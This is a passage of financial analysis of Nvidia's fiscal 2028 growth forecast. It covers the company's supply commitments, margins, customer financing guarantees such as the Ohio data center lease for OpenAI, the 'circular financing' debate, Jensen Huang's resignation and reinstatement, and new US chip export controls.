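By a rough calculation, Nvidia's inventory and purchase commitments would cover 77% of the direct costs of its forecast sales. At a gross margin of 72.5%, revenue of $695 billion would mean about $191 billion of direct costs. At the end of July, Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory and had promised to buy another $92 billion by January. The sales it expected in the rest of fiscal 2027 would use about $63 billion of that supply, leaving about $60 billion. Adding the $87 billion committed for fiscal 2028 gives roughly $147 billion.

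The real share was probably lower, because Nvidia must also end fiscal 2028 with parts in stock, and some of the money may reserve factory space instead of buying components. But having contracts for even two-thirds of a year's costs six months before the year begins strongly supports a forecast. The remainder presumably depended on orders Nvidia had discussed with suppliers but not yet signed, and the commitments it has added since August have probably covered much of it. Some of those commitments are for later years, since Kress said in November that supply agreements now run to the end of the decade, Kerravala reports.

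### What happens to the contracts if demand falls

Nvidia cannot cancel all of its orders with suppliers, so the contracts that support the forecast could become a burden if sales fall short. If revenue reaches $741 billion in fiscal 2028, the $390 billion in commitments would equal a little under two years of direct costs at the expected margin. If revenue stays at the fiscal 2027 level of about $424 billion, they would equal more than three years of those costs.

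The July schedule could leave Nvidia with too much memory even if it hasn't bought too much overall. The $88 billion committed for fiscal 2029 would support only about $320 billion of revenue, so sales could fall by more than half from the fiscal 2028 forecast before the total was too high. But Nvidia can't build a computer from memory alone. Suppose $60 billion of the $88 billion is for memory, and memory makes up 40% of direct costs (both numbers are invented). The memory contracts would then match revenue of about $545 billion, and any lower figure would leave Nvidia with surplus memory. It might not be able to save the surplus, because a new generation, Feynman, is due in 2028 and may require a different kind. And if the contracts fix today's high prices, Nvidia will keep paying them after the shortage ends.

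Nvidia has already had a small version of this problem. In 2025, US export restrictions stopped sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for China, and left Nvidia with inventory and purchase commitments it could not use. It took a $4.5 billion charge, which reduced its gross margin for the first half of fiscal 2026 by about five percentage points. That charge came from losing one product in one country, so a general fall in demand would be much more expensive, as it was for the network equipment maker Cisco, which had to write off inventory in 2001 after the dot-com boom.

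### The effect on gross margin

In November 2025, Kress said Nvidia was trying to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies despite rising costs. In August 2026 she lowered that expectation:

| Period | August guidance | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | – | 75.0% reported in August |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | 74%, plus or minus half a point | 74.8% reported in November |
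| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 | 71% to 72% | 71% to 72%, unchanged |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72% to 73% | 72% to 73%, unchanged |

Nvidia reported the third-quarter result, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the November guidance for the fourth quarter. Eastmoney attributes the better third-quarter margin to the mix of products Nvidia sold, and reports that Kress still expected the margin to be lowest in the fourth quarter.

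Timing may explain why one good quarter did not change the outlook. A company records the cost of a part when it sells the finished product, so memory that Nvidia bought at higher prices in the summer may not affect its margin until the winter. The margin then recovers a little in fiscal 2028, when the price increases begin.

On revenue of $695 billion, the difference between the old margin and the new one is:

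- At 75%, gross profit is $521 billion.
- At 72.5%, the middle of the fiscal 2028 range, it is $504 billion.

Nvidia would therefore keep about $17 billion less from the same sales, or roughly 3%. That is small next to the expected growth. If Nvidia meets its November guidance for the fourth quarter and the 75% forecast for the following year, gross profit will grow by about 72% in fiscal 2028, nearly as fast as revenue.

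Nvidia's margin can fall without reducing its profit on each system. Suppose a system used to sell for $100 and cost $25 to make, a margin of 75%. If Nvidia raises the price to $115 and its margin falls to 72.5%, the cost must have risen to about $31.60. Gross profit still rises from $75 to about $83.40. The margin falls because the cost rose by 26% and the price by only 15%. To keep its 75% margin, Nvidia would have to charge about $126.

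### Higher prices or more chips

Kress called the price increases planned for early fiscal 2028 "executed", which suggests customers had already agreed to them. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) also links the new pricing to rising costs. Nvidia has not said how much of the growth forecast comes from prices.

The table shows how much of the August forecast different average price increases would explain if they applied to everything Nvidia sells for the whole year.

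| Average price increase | Revenue growth without it | Fiscal 2028 revenue that comes from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – |
| 10% | 55% | $63 billion |
| 15% | 48% | $91 billion |
| 20% | 42% | $116 billion |

The price increase of about 15% that Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial described in August would leave growth of 48% at constant prices, close to the 44% revenue growth analysts had expected before the call. If they had assumed no price increases, higher prices could account for most of the surprise. Some had probably allowed for an increase, though, since Birmingham's note came out before the forecast. Customers with older contracts may also pay the old prices for part of the year, which would make the average increase smaller.

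Growth at constant prices is not the same as growth in the number of chips, because Rubin systems contain more valuable equipment than the Blackwell systems they replace. The estimate that Nvidia would equip about a fifth more gigawatts in fiscal 2028 makes it possible to separate the two. If the $40 billion that Nvidia expects to earn per gigawatt with Rubin already includes a price increase of 15%, then growth of 70% breaks down as follows:

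1.20 (gigawatts) × 1.15 (prices) × 1.23 (more valuable equipment per gigawatt) ≈ 1.70

No single factor dominates on these assumptions. The assumptions are rough, but they fit the planned growth in substrates, and they suggest that Nvidia can reach its forecast by increasing physical output by much less than 70%. Nvidia may therefore still meet the forecast if a supplier can deliver only 35% more parts.

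### Whether the shortage is real

Outsiders can see how much Nvidia sells but not how much more it would have sold with unlimited parts, so they largely have to trust Nvidia about the size of the shortfall. Nvidia also benefits when people believe its products are scarce, because customers order earlier and accept higher prices, and investors can attribute slower growth to production problems instead of weaker demand.

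The memory shortage is almost certainly real. PC buyers are paying more because of it too, and Nvidia had little reason to make up a cost that forced it to lower its margin guidance. Nvidia's supply commitments are further evidence that management believes in the demand, since promising suppliers $390 billion just to support a sales pitch would be reckless, but management could still be wrong about the demand.

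The third quarter is a better test. Nvidia delivered $7.8 billion more than the middle of its guidance, and customers took all of it. Its gross margin was also higher than it had forecast, whereas a company usually has to offer discounts to sell extra stock to reluctant buyers. Together with rising GPU rental prices, this is good evidence that customers wanted more equipment than they were getting, at least in autumn 2026.

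Nvidia's pricing fits a supply shortage less well. In a textbook shortage, the seller raises its price until demand falls to the amount it can supply. Nvidia says customers want about 18% more than it can deliver (2.0 ÷ 1.7), yet it is letting its margin fall instead of passing on the full increase in its costs. It may have agreed some prices before memory became so expensive, or it may worry that charging more would push large customers towards their own chips. Kress said in November that she was confident about pricing but might adjust it in response to competition. A company with more buyers than it can supply might limit price increases to protect later sales, but it might also do so because customers would buy less if prices rose further.

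Nvidia's payment terms also raise doubt about whether supply is what limits its growth. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 days in the previous quarter, because Nvidia had given some customers with strong credit ratings more time on large orders. Nvidia also guarantees some customers' data center leases. Sellers don't normally need to offer this kind of help when they can sell everything they make. However, Nvidia may have given the extra time in return for commitments to several quarters of purchases.

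Part of the constraint may also lie outside Nvidia's supply chain. Schneider's list of possible bottlenecks included electricity and data center buildings as well as memory and chips, and Huang did not separate them in his answer. Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites are ready, so a company that wants 100,000 GPUs but has no powered building for them would add to demand but could not take delivery, even if Nvidia had more memory. If many of the unmet orders are like this, a better supply of parts will raise Nvidia's sales by less than the gap between 70% and 100% suggests.

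## How Nvidia helps finance its own customers

Nvidia helps some customers pay for data centers even though it says it can't make enough chips to meet demand. It says it does this because the fastest-growing buyers can't yet borrow enough to build what they need. A landlord who builds a data center for a single tenant wants to be sure of 15 or 20 years of rent, and frontier labs and neoclouds are too young to offer that assurance. Nvidia expects the big cloud companies to keep securing their own sites.

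Agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers' credit, and borrowers in the upper grades, called investment-grade, can borrow large sums cheaply for decades. Kress said in August that the frontier labs lack this kind of financing, according to FactSet's transcript. Nvidia earned $118 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, so a landlord or lender will accept Nvidia's promise to pay when it would hesitate to accept a lab's.

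### Shares in the labs

Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, giving them cash in exchange for shares. If a lab fails, Nvidia can lose no more than it paid.

Kress called the $50 billion a small fraction of the free cash flow that Nvidia expected "over the same period", without saying which period. Free cash flow is the cash left after running the business and buying equipment. The $50 billion isn't small by recent standards. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in companies of all kinds, about 61% of its $69.9 billion in free cash flow.

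Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in other companies at the end of July and had promised to buy another $25 billion. Rising share values added $23.7 billion to pre-tax profit in the first half, about a sixth of the total. Most of that gain was unrealized, and temporary restrictions limit the sale of $36.9 billion of Nvidia's listed holdings. A fall in AI share prices would therefore reduce Nvidia's reported profit, though it would not directly affect the revenue in the forecast.

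### The Ohio campus

The largest arrangement is for data centers at a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and run the data centers, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the lease as ten years. Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments on the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, call the guarantee one of Nvidia's largest infrastructure financing commitments.

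Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee as long as OpenAI pays. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment for 20 years, with limited exceptions. This exclusivity is valuable because OpenAI is designing its own chip and could otherwise have filled the buildings with it. Nvidia expects to sell $150 billion to $200 billion of equipment there in each generation. At a gross margin of 72.5%, that would bring $109 billion to $145 billion of gross profit, so one generation could earn more than the guarantee could ever cost. But the guarantee covers only buildings and power, so someone still has to finance the chips.

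Nvidia, the project's chip supplier, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the landlord. Nvidia is also an investor in the tenant, OpenAI, which already owns shares in SB Energy.

Hong (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion. Part of the reduction may only be a postponement, because Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site. At the same rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt, that would add $94 billion and bring the total to nearly $200 billion.

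### What would happen in a default

The campus will open in nine phases, and each phase's guarantee takes effect only when its lease begins and the data center is ready for use. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in fiscal 2029, so it can't owe anything under these guarantees during fiscal 2028.

Suppose that OpenAI later stops paying rent on one building. Under the form of contract that Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator, events would run roughly as follows:

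1. SB Energy tells Nvidia about the missed payment. Nvidia may pay in OpenAI's place, which keeps the lease alive, but it doesn't have to.
2. If the time for paying runs out, or OpenAI becomes insolvent, and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it, SB Energy sends Nvidia a formal notice.
3. Nvidia checks the claim and covers certain costs in the meantime. SB Energy has to use up OpenAI's security deposit and any debt reserve before it asks Nvidia for running costs.
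4. Nvidia chooses what happens to the building. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it keeps paying the costs.
5. Unless someone takes over the lease, Nvidia pays SB Energy's covered loss, up to the limit for that building. SB Energy must also pursue OpenAI's parent company and any insurance, and whatever it recovers lowers Nvidia's limit.

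OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but a promise from an insolvent company may be worth little.

Nvidia blacked out the formula for the covered loss. The contract's defined terms include a "guaranteed minimum value" and the proceeds of selling the property, so Nvidia probably pays some or all of the difference between the two. The table is based on that reading, and its other assumptions are invented: nine equal phases that open on the same day, limits that fall evenly over 20 years, and a landlord who recovers 60% of the guaranteed amount.

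| Years of rent paid before the default | Limit for one building | Limit for all nine | Nvidia's payment for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.7 billion | $105 billion | $42 billion |
| 5 | $8.8 billion | $79 billion | $32 billion |
| 10 | $5.8 billion | $53 billion | $21 billion |
| 15 | $2.9 billion | $26 billion | $11 billion |

If OpenAI defaulted on one building after five years and SB Energy sold it for $6 billion, Nvidia would pay about $2.8 billion. The last column is more useful, because a company that can't pay rent on one building probably can't pay on the other eight either. The real limits may fall more slowly at first, as a mortgage balance does.

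The guarantee ends early if OpenAI or its parent reaches a specified credit rating or provides a guarantee from a bank with a high enough rating. Nvidia therefore remains the guarantor for as long as OpenAI looks risky.

### Another lab, and leases that Nvidia signed itself

Nvidia will also provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing capacity for another frontier lab. Kress did not name the lab or give a dollar limit. At the Ohio rate, the limit would be about $49 billion, but the terms could be quite different. She stressed that this lab had also secured a substantial amount of Nvidia equipment without help.

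Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data center leases that it intends to hand over to other companies. The leases run for about 15 years and start in fiscal 2028 and 2029. Nvidia is the tenant on these leases from the start, so it loses money if nobody takes them over or if the handover is late. Some of this space may be for the unnamed lab, but Nvidia hasn't said so.

An older set of guarantees covers the leases of some neoclouds. Nvidia could owe up to $3.5 billion on these, and the neoclouds have set aside $712 million that would cover part of it. Nvidia values the guarantees at close to nothing in its accounts, which implies that it thinks defaults are unlikely.

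### Minimum revenue for neoclouds

Banks that lend to a neocloud usually want one reliable customer to sign up for the whole data center. Many neoclouds would rather rent to lots of smaller customers, who often pay more but sign shorter contracts. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia began promising some neoclouds a minimum amount of revenue so that lenders would accept these smaller customers.

Suppose a neocloud could earn $100 million a year from a data center, and Nvidia promises it at least $40 million. In a simple version of the deal:

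- If customers rent $90 million of capacity, Nvidia pays nothing and receives an agreed share of the $50 million above the minimum.
- If they rent only $25 million, Nvidia pays the other $15 million and gets computing time for its money.

Nvidia also sells the neocloud its equipment at the start, so Kress said it "get[s] paid twice". In a weak market, however, Nvidia would in effect hand back part of the sale price. It could use some of the computing time for its own research, but it warns that it may not be able to use or resell everything it has to buy. The neocloud can take capacity away from Nvidia whenever another customer offers more, so Nvidia will tend to end up with capacity when nobody else wants it.

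These promises totalled $36 billion at the end of July and typically last six years. Of that, $6 billion falls in fiscal 2028, less than 1% of the revenue Nvidia expects that year. The equipment the promises help sell could be worth much more, since Nvidia guarantees only a portion of each data center's capacity and books the hardware sale up front.

### Money from outside lenders

In August, Nvidia announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The six firms would raise the money from other investors and decide which projects to fund. Labs and other customers would use it to build data centers or gain access to them.

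At Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for about 8.3 gigawatts. If Nvidia sold $40 billion of products for each gigawatt, its sales would total about $333 billion. But the parties have signed only memorandums of understanding, which Nvidia acknowledges may not lead to final agreements. Nvidia has also given no timetable, so it would be a mistake to count on much of this money in fiscal 2028.

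If the plans go ahead, the lenders would carry most of the risk. Nvidia may support the "residual value" of some projects, which generally means promising that used equipment will still be worth a certain amount after some years. Such a promise would conflict with Nvidia's practice of releasing a better product every year, because Nvidia would lose money if its new chips made the old ones obsolete faster than expected.

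### Slower payment and lower cash flow

Nvidia also gives its strongest customers more time to pay, but not the labs that struggle to borrow. Payment is normally due shortly after delivery. Investment-grade companies building large data centers can get between 90 days and a year.

These terms account for the rise in the average wait from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July, a measure that compares unpaid bills with sales:

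$63.1 billion owed ÷ $96.2 billion of quarterly revenue × 91 days ≈ 60 days

If the wait for payment had stayed at 45 days, customers would have owed about $48 billion, so the change delayed roughly $15 billion of cash. Cash flow from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion in the same quarter. NVIDIA attributes the fall to higher tax payments and to working capital, meaning cash tied up in things like customers' unpaid bills and inventory, which it was building up for Rubin. The tax increase was mostly a matter of timing, because NVIDIA made two federal tax payments that quarter and none in the previous one.

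The fall looks less alarming across the two quarters together, when Nvidia collected $74.4 billion of operating cash, about three-quarters of its adjusted profit. The 45-day wait was also unusually short. Company results reproduced by Boardroom Alpha show waits of 53 and 54 days in two consecutive quarters of 2025.

The strong third quarter makes it unlikely that slow payment is a sign of reluctant buyers. But five direct customers owed 70% of the unpaid bills in July, so a payment problem at one of them, even if unlikely, would be large.

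### Maximum exposure and expected loss

On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America put Nvidia's total commitments at about $500 billion. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) added up supply purchases, guarantees, leases and shares to get $581 billion. These totals are poor measures of risk, because Nvidia would lose money on each part in different circumstances, and some parts are the cost of making its products.

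| Item, July or August 2026 | Amount | When Nvidia would lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and manufacturing capacity ($390 billion by October) | $279 billion | It can't sell the finished products at a good price |
| Cloud services for its own research | $29 billion | It needs less computing than it has booked |
| Data centers for its own use | $25 billion | It needs less space than it has leased |
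| Shares it already owns | $99 billion | The companies lose value |
| Shares it has promised to buy | $25 billion | The same, after it has paid |
| Minimum revenue for neoclouds | $36 billion | Other customers don't rent the capacity |
| Leases it plans to hand over | $20 billion | Nobody takes them |
| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | Tenants default and landlords can't recover their losses |

The last three rows total $164.5 billion, the closest available measure of how much Nvidia has promised on its customers' behalf. That total excludes the credit support for the unnamed lab, unless some of these leases are part of that support.

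This is still a maximum, and Nvidia would have to be very unlucky to pay all of it. A rough way to estimate the likely cost of a guarantee is:

expected loss = chance of default × amount still guaranteed × share not recovered

For Ohio, suppose there is a 20% chance that OpenAI defaults after five years, and that SB Energy then recovers 60% of the guaranteed amount. The expected loss is 0.20 × $79 billion × 0.40, or about $6 billion. With a 50% chance of default and a 40% recovery, it is about $24 billion. Either sum is easily affordable for a company that earned almost $60 billion in one quarter. (These probabilities are purely illustrative.)

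This calculation is weak because the losses would tend to come together. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when an empty data center in Ohio would be hardest to rent out. At the same time, Nvidia's other investments would be falling in value, neoclouds would be asking for their minimum revenue, and Nvidia would have memory on order for computers it could no longer sell. An average doesn't show this, so the bad case deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it.

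The guarantees could hurt Nvidia's own credit rating. Rating agencies can treat a guarantee as debt if they think the company is likely to have to pay it. At worst, they would count all $105 billion, raising Nvidia's debt from $33 billion to about $138 billion. That total equals roughly seven months of operating profit at the pace of the first half, which would be modest for most companies, but Nvidia's profit could shrink quickly in a downturn. The company warns investors that changes to its rating could make borrowing harder. It sold $25 billion of bonds in June, at about 5% for ten years, but it signed the Ohio guarantees two months later, so that rate is little evidence of how lenders see them.

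### How much of the forecast depends on the supported labs

Kress expected one-quarter of Nvidia's business to come from supported labs, which would be roughly $170 billion of fiscal 2028 revenue based on the August figures. She said the rest of the equipment would go to investment-grade companies or to customers backed by one.

Even if the labs spent all of Nvidia's $50 billion investment on its chips in fiscal 2028, that would cover less than 30% of the $170 billion. The rest would have to come from the labs' own customers, other investors and lenders. OpenAI has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, worth $300 billion to $480 billion based on Nvidia's figures for Blackwell and Rubin. It will need to raise nearly all of that money from sources other than Nvidia.

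If the labs bought a third less than planned and no one else bought those chips, Nvidia's revenue would grow by about 56% instead of 70%. If the labs bought nothing, it would grow by about 27%.

But other customers would probably buy many of those chips. If the supported labs also account for a quarter of the $818 billion of total demand, everyone else wants about $614 billion of equipment. That is enough for growth of 50%, still more than analysts had expected before the call. The forecast therefore looks fairly resilient to the failure of one lab, but it is less resilient to a general loss of confidence in AI, which would also hurt the cloud companies that rent chips to the labs.

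The Ohio campus opens too late to add much to fiscal 2028 revenue, except for any equipment Nvidia delivers early. The guarantee must be meant mainly to secure sales for later years, when supply may have caught up with demand and OpenAI may have more of its own chips.

### The circular financing objection

Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia's money or credit comes back to it as revenue. Axios expected the Ohio deal to revive fears of a bubble that could threaten the wider financial system. Nvidia has better answers to some parts of the critics' argument than to others.

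Nobody disputes that Nvidia supports companies that then buy its products, and Kress acknowledged on the August call that some people would call this support circular. Huang answered the charge in an online essay published with the Ohio announcement, writing "No. OpenAI will pay the lease", as quoted by The State of AI. This fairly describes what should happen, because a guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults. His answer doesn't apply to the $50 billion of investments, which give the labs cash they can spend on chips.

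Critics argue that the AI labs would buy less without Nvidia's financial help, so some of the demand is artificial. Nvidia replies that the labs have huge numbers of real users and too little computing power, but lack a long credit history. Rising GPU rents and Anthropic's revenue are good evidence of real use. But Anthropic's success doesn't show that OpenAI, the tenant in Ohio, can pay its rent for 20 years.

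Nvidia also acknowledges in its filings that limited access to capital could slow customers' building plans and its own growth. Its financial support must therefore increase sales at some stage, or it would have little reason to offer it. The support helps customers buy sooner and on a larger scale than lenders would otherwise allow, but purchases that serve paying users are not "artificial". Whether the support is wise depends on whether lenders were too cautious.

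If AI disappointed, Nvidia would lose sales and also lose money on its investments and guarantees. Kress says the risk is limited because Nvidia's equipment suits many kinds of work, and other customers can use it if a partner changes its plans, Fortune (2026) reports. This is a strong argument if one lab loses customers to another, since the winner would need more computing power and could take over the loser's data centers. But the argument is weak if demand falls everywhere, because every owner would then be looking for new tenants. The exclusivity clause in Ohio could make that search harder, because a company that uses Google's chips or its own could not move in unless Nvidia relaxed the rule.

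Finally, critics worry that Nvidia's backing stops lenders from checking whether its customers are financially sound. Kress said of the neocloud deals that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits". Outside lenders do risk their own money and would probably refuse a project that made no sense. But a lender with a guarantee from Nvidia has much less reason to study the tenant. The Ohio contract states that the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee, so that landlord, at least, wasn't willing to rely on OpenAI alone.

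The objection is therefore mostly right about the risks but mostly wrong about where the revenue comes from. It is also hard to reconcile with the chip shortage. If Nvidia really can sell everything it makes in fiscal 2028, financing one customer mainly changes who gets the chips that year and has little effect on total sales.

### Lucent and Nortel

The usual historical comparison is with Lucent of the United States and Nortel of Canada, which made equipment for telephone and internet networks. In the late 1990s, both lent new telecoms companies money to buy their equipment. By 2000, Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customers in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Many of the new companies had built far more capacity than they could sell. When investors stopped funding them, they went bankrupt and couldn't repay. One was Winstar, a wireless internet company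 to which Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion. Lucent's revenue fell by more than half in two years. Nortel never fully recovered and filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

Nvidia's $108.5 billion in guarantees is of a similar relative size, at about a quarter of its expected revenue for fiscal 2027. The customers it supports are also young companies that depend on investors' enthusiasm, and it has expanded its support while almost everyone in the industry expects rapid growth.

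The comparison with Lucent fails in important ways. Lucent lent customers the purchase price of its equipment, so if a customer defaulted, Lucent might never be paid for goods it had already delivered. Nvidia mostly guarantees rent on buildings. The largest guarantees start in fiscal 2029 and then shrink over 20 years. Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent was, which gives it a much larger cushion against losses. Its operating profit was 66% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, and secwatch.observer reports that it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the following quarter.

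The other big difference is how much customers use what they buy. Much of the fibre-optic cable laid during the telecoms boom carried no traffic for years, whereas Kress says customers are using all of Nvidia's computing capacity in every cloud. High use today doesn't guarantee high use in 2028, when far more capacity will be running. Telecoms executives were also confident that internet traffic would fill their networks, and it eventually did, but too late for many of the companies that built them.

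Lost sales hurt Lucent more than unpaid debts did, because its established customers, the large telephone companies, also cut their spending. The same would probably be true of Nvidia. If Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue came in a third below its current forecast of about $741 billion, the company would lose roughly $180 billion of gross profit, well over the most it could owe in Ohio.

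## How the forecast has held up, and what could make it fail

Nobody can check Nvidia's growth forecast directly yet, because fiscal 2028 doesn't begin until 1 February 2027. But since August the company has reported another quarter, raised the forecast, lost and regained its chief executive, and come under new export controls.

### A strong third quarter and a higher forecast

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 7% above the middle of its guidance. Analysts had expected $109 billion, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). For the fourth quarter, Nvidia forecast $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3% instead of its usual 2%. Even the bottom of that range, about $126 billion, is above the $125 billion that analysts expected.

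Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%. With expected fiscal 2027 revenue of $423.6 billion, that implies fiscal 2028 revenue of about $741 billion, $46 billion more than the midpoint of the August estimates. About $25 billion of the increase comes from the higher fiscal 2027 base ($14.6 billion × 1.70) and about $21 billion from the higher growth rate ($423.6 billion × 0.05). Compared with the bottom of the August range, $690 billion, the increase is about $51 billion, of which $30 billion comes from the higher base.

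Nvidia seems to expect larger deliveries in fiscal 2028 than it did in August. It raised its forecast growth rate and attributed the change to rising demand and more support from suppliers, EconoTimes reports. If it had only made some sales early, it would have kept its fiscal 2028 revenue forecast at $695 billion and cut the growth rate to 64%.

### Huang's resignation and return

On 12 November, five days before the results, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the resignation followed revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes scrutiny of Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed,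 a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls by diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Colette Kress served as interim chief executive for 11 days while remaining chief financial officer. Harvey Jones, a technology investor, became the board's first chair. Jones said on the November results call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but it changed its mind within a week. On 23 November, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. It had consulted senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump called his own intervention "very important", according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026).

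A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. Nvidia has also formed a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US securities regulator has opened a civil inquiry into whether the company's disclosures misled investors.

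Huang's absence probably mattered less for fiscal 2028 than for later years. Kress had given the August forecast herself, and she raised it while he was gone. By then Nvidia had signed many of its supply contracts for the year, and customers were already building most of the data centers. But Nolan reports that some investors feared Nvidia's investments and its support for other companies might weaken without him. Kress expected labs that Nvidia supported to provide a quarter of next year's business, so pulling back from those deals could have affected the forecast too.

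### How the shares responded

Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) gives the share price moves on the day of the resignation, and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) gives that week's fall. The other figures come from Oreskovic, Associated Press and EconoTimes.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
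| 12 November | Huang resigns | Down 12% to 14% at the open, but only about 4% by midday |
| Five trading days to 13 November | | Down 12.75% |
| 17 November | Third-quarter results and the 75% forecast | Up more than 2% after hours |
| 16 to 20 November | New export rule on the 16th, results on the 17th | Down nearly 23% over the week |
| 23 November | Nvidia announces Huang's return | Up 31.5% |
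| 1 December | Kress repeats the 75% forecast | Already up 5% before the market opened |

The first forecast helped lift Nvidia's shares by 8.7% in August. In November, the company beat its guidance and raised the forecast, but still lost almost a quarter of its value in a week. According to The Straits Times, investors were worried about heavy borrowing to pay for AI, doubtful returns, and political scrutiny after Democrats swept the midterm elections.

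The rise on 23 November brought the shares back to roughly where they had closed on 13 November (0.77 × 1.315 ≈ 1.01). It added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value, the largest one-day gain by any company, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Nvidia did not change its forecast between those dates. Investors may have trusted the forecast more with Huang in charge, but such large moves probably reflected expectations for the years after fiscal 2028 and the general mood about AI more than confidence in the forecast. The share price is therefore a poor measure of whether the forecast is right.

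On 1 December, Kress told the UBS conference that "everything is completely still intact". The shares had risen before the market opened, so her remarks can't have caused that gain. Her statement shows that neither the new export rule nor Huang's return had led Nvidia to change its two-week-old forecast, but repeating a forecast is weak evidence that it will come true.

### The new export controls

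The US had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Tang reports that overseas data centers serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the department sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted.

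*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the department considers public comments. Reports disagree about when it takes effect. Tang says it took effect immediately, while *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 19 November and *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026) says in 90 days. Different parts of the rule may have different start dates.

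Nvidia's forecast excludes data center computing revenue from China, but it presumably includes sales to companies such as a Malaysian cloud provider with Chinese customers. The new rule could reduce those sales. Nvidia does not publish their size, and its breakdown of sales by country has been an unreliable way to estimate them. In fiscal 2025, for example, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its products there.

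The loss should be small while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can send equipment meant for Malaysia to a customer in Texas that has a building ready. Nvidia raised its forecast the day after the department issued the rule, and Kress said in December that demand still exceeded supply despite the new controls.

Congress could tighten export controls further. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China and having the Commerce Department track AI chips. After Huang's return, lawmakers from both parties called for tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips.

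### Nvidia's guidance record

Nvidia's releases for the past two years show how its revenue compared with the middle of its guidance:

| Quarter to | Guidance | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $37.5 billion | $39.3 billion | +5% |
| April 2025 | $43.0 billion | $44.1 billion | +3% |
| July 2025 | $45.0 billion | $46.7 billion | +4% |
| October 2025 | $54.0 billion | $57.0 billion | +6% |
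| January 2026 | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | +5% |
| April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | +5% |
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | +6% |
| October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +7% |

Nvidia beat its guidance by the least in the quarter to April 2025, when new US restrictions stopped it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20 chips to China.

Nvidia missed some forecasts badly before the AI boom. In November 2018, it forecast revenue of $2.70 billion for the quarter to January 2019 and took in $2.21 billion, 18% less. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying gaming GPUs, and when they stopped, shops and distributors were left with too many. Sales in China weakened at the same time, and some data center customers put off purchases. In May 2022, Nvidia forecast $8.10 billion for the quarter to July and took in $6.70 billion, 17% less, because demand for gaming chips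 fell sharply. It also recorded a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory and for parts it had promised to buy when it expected higher sales.

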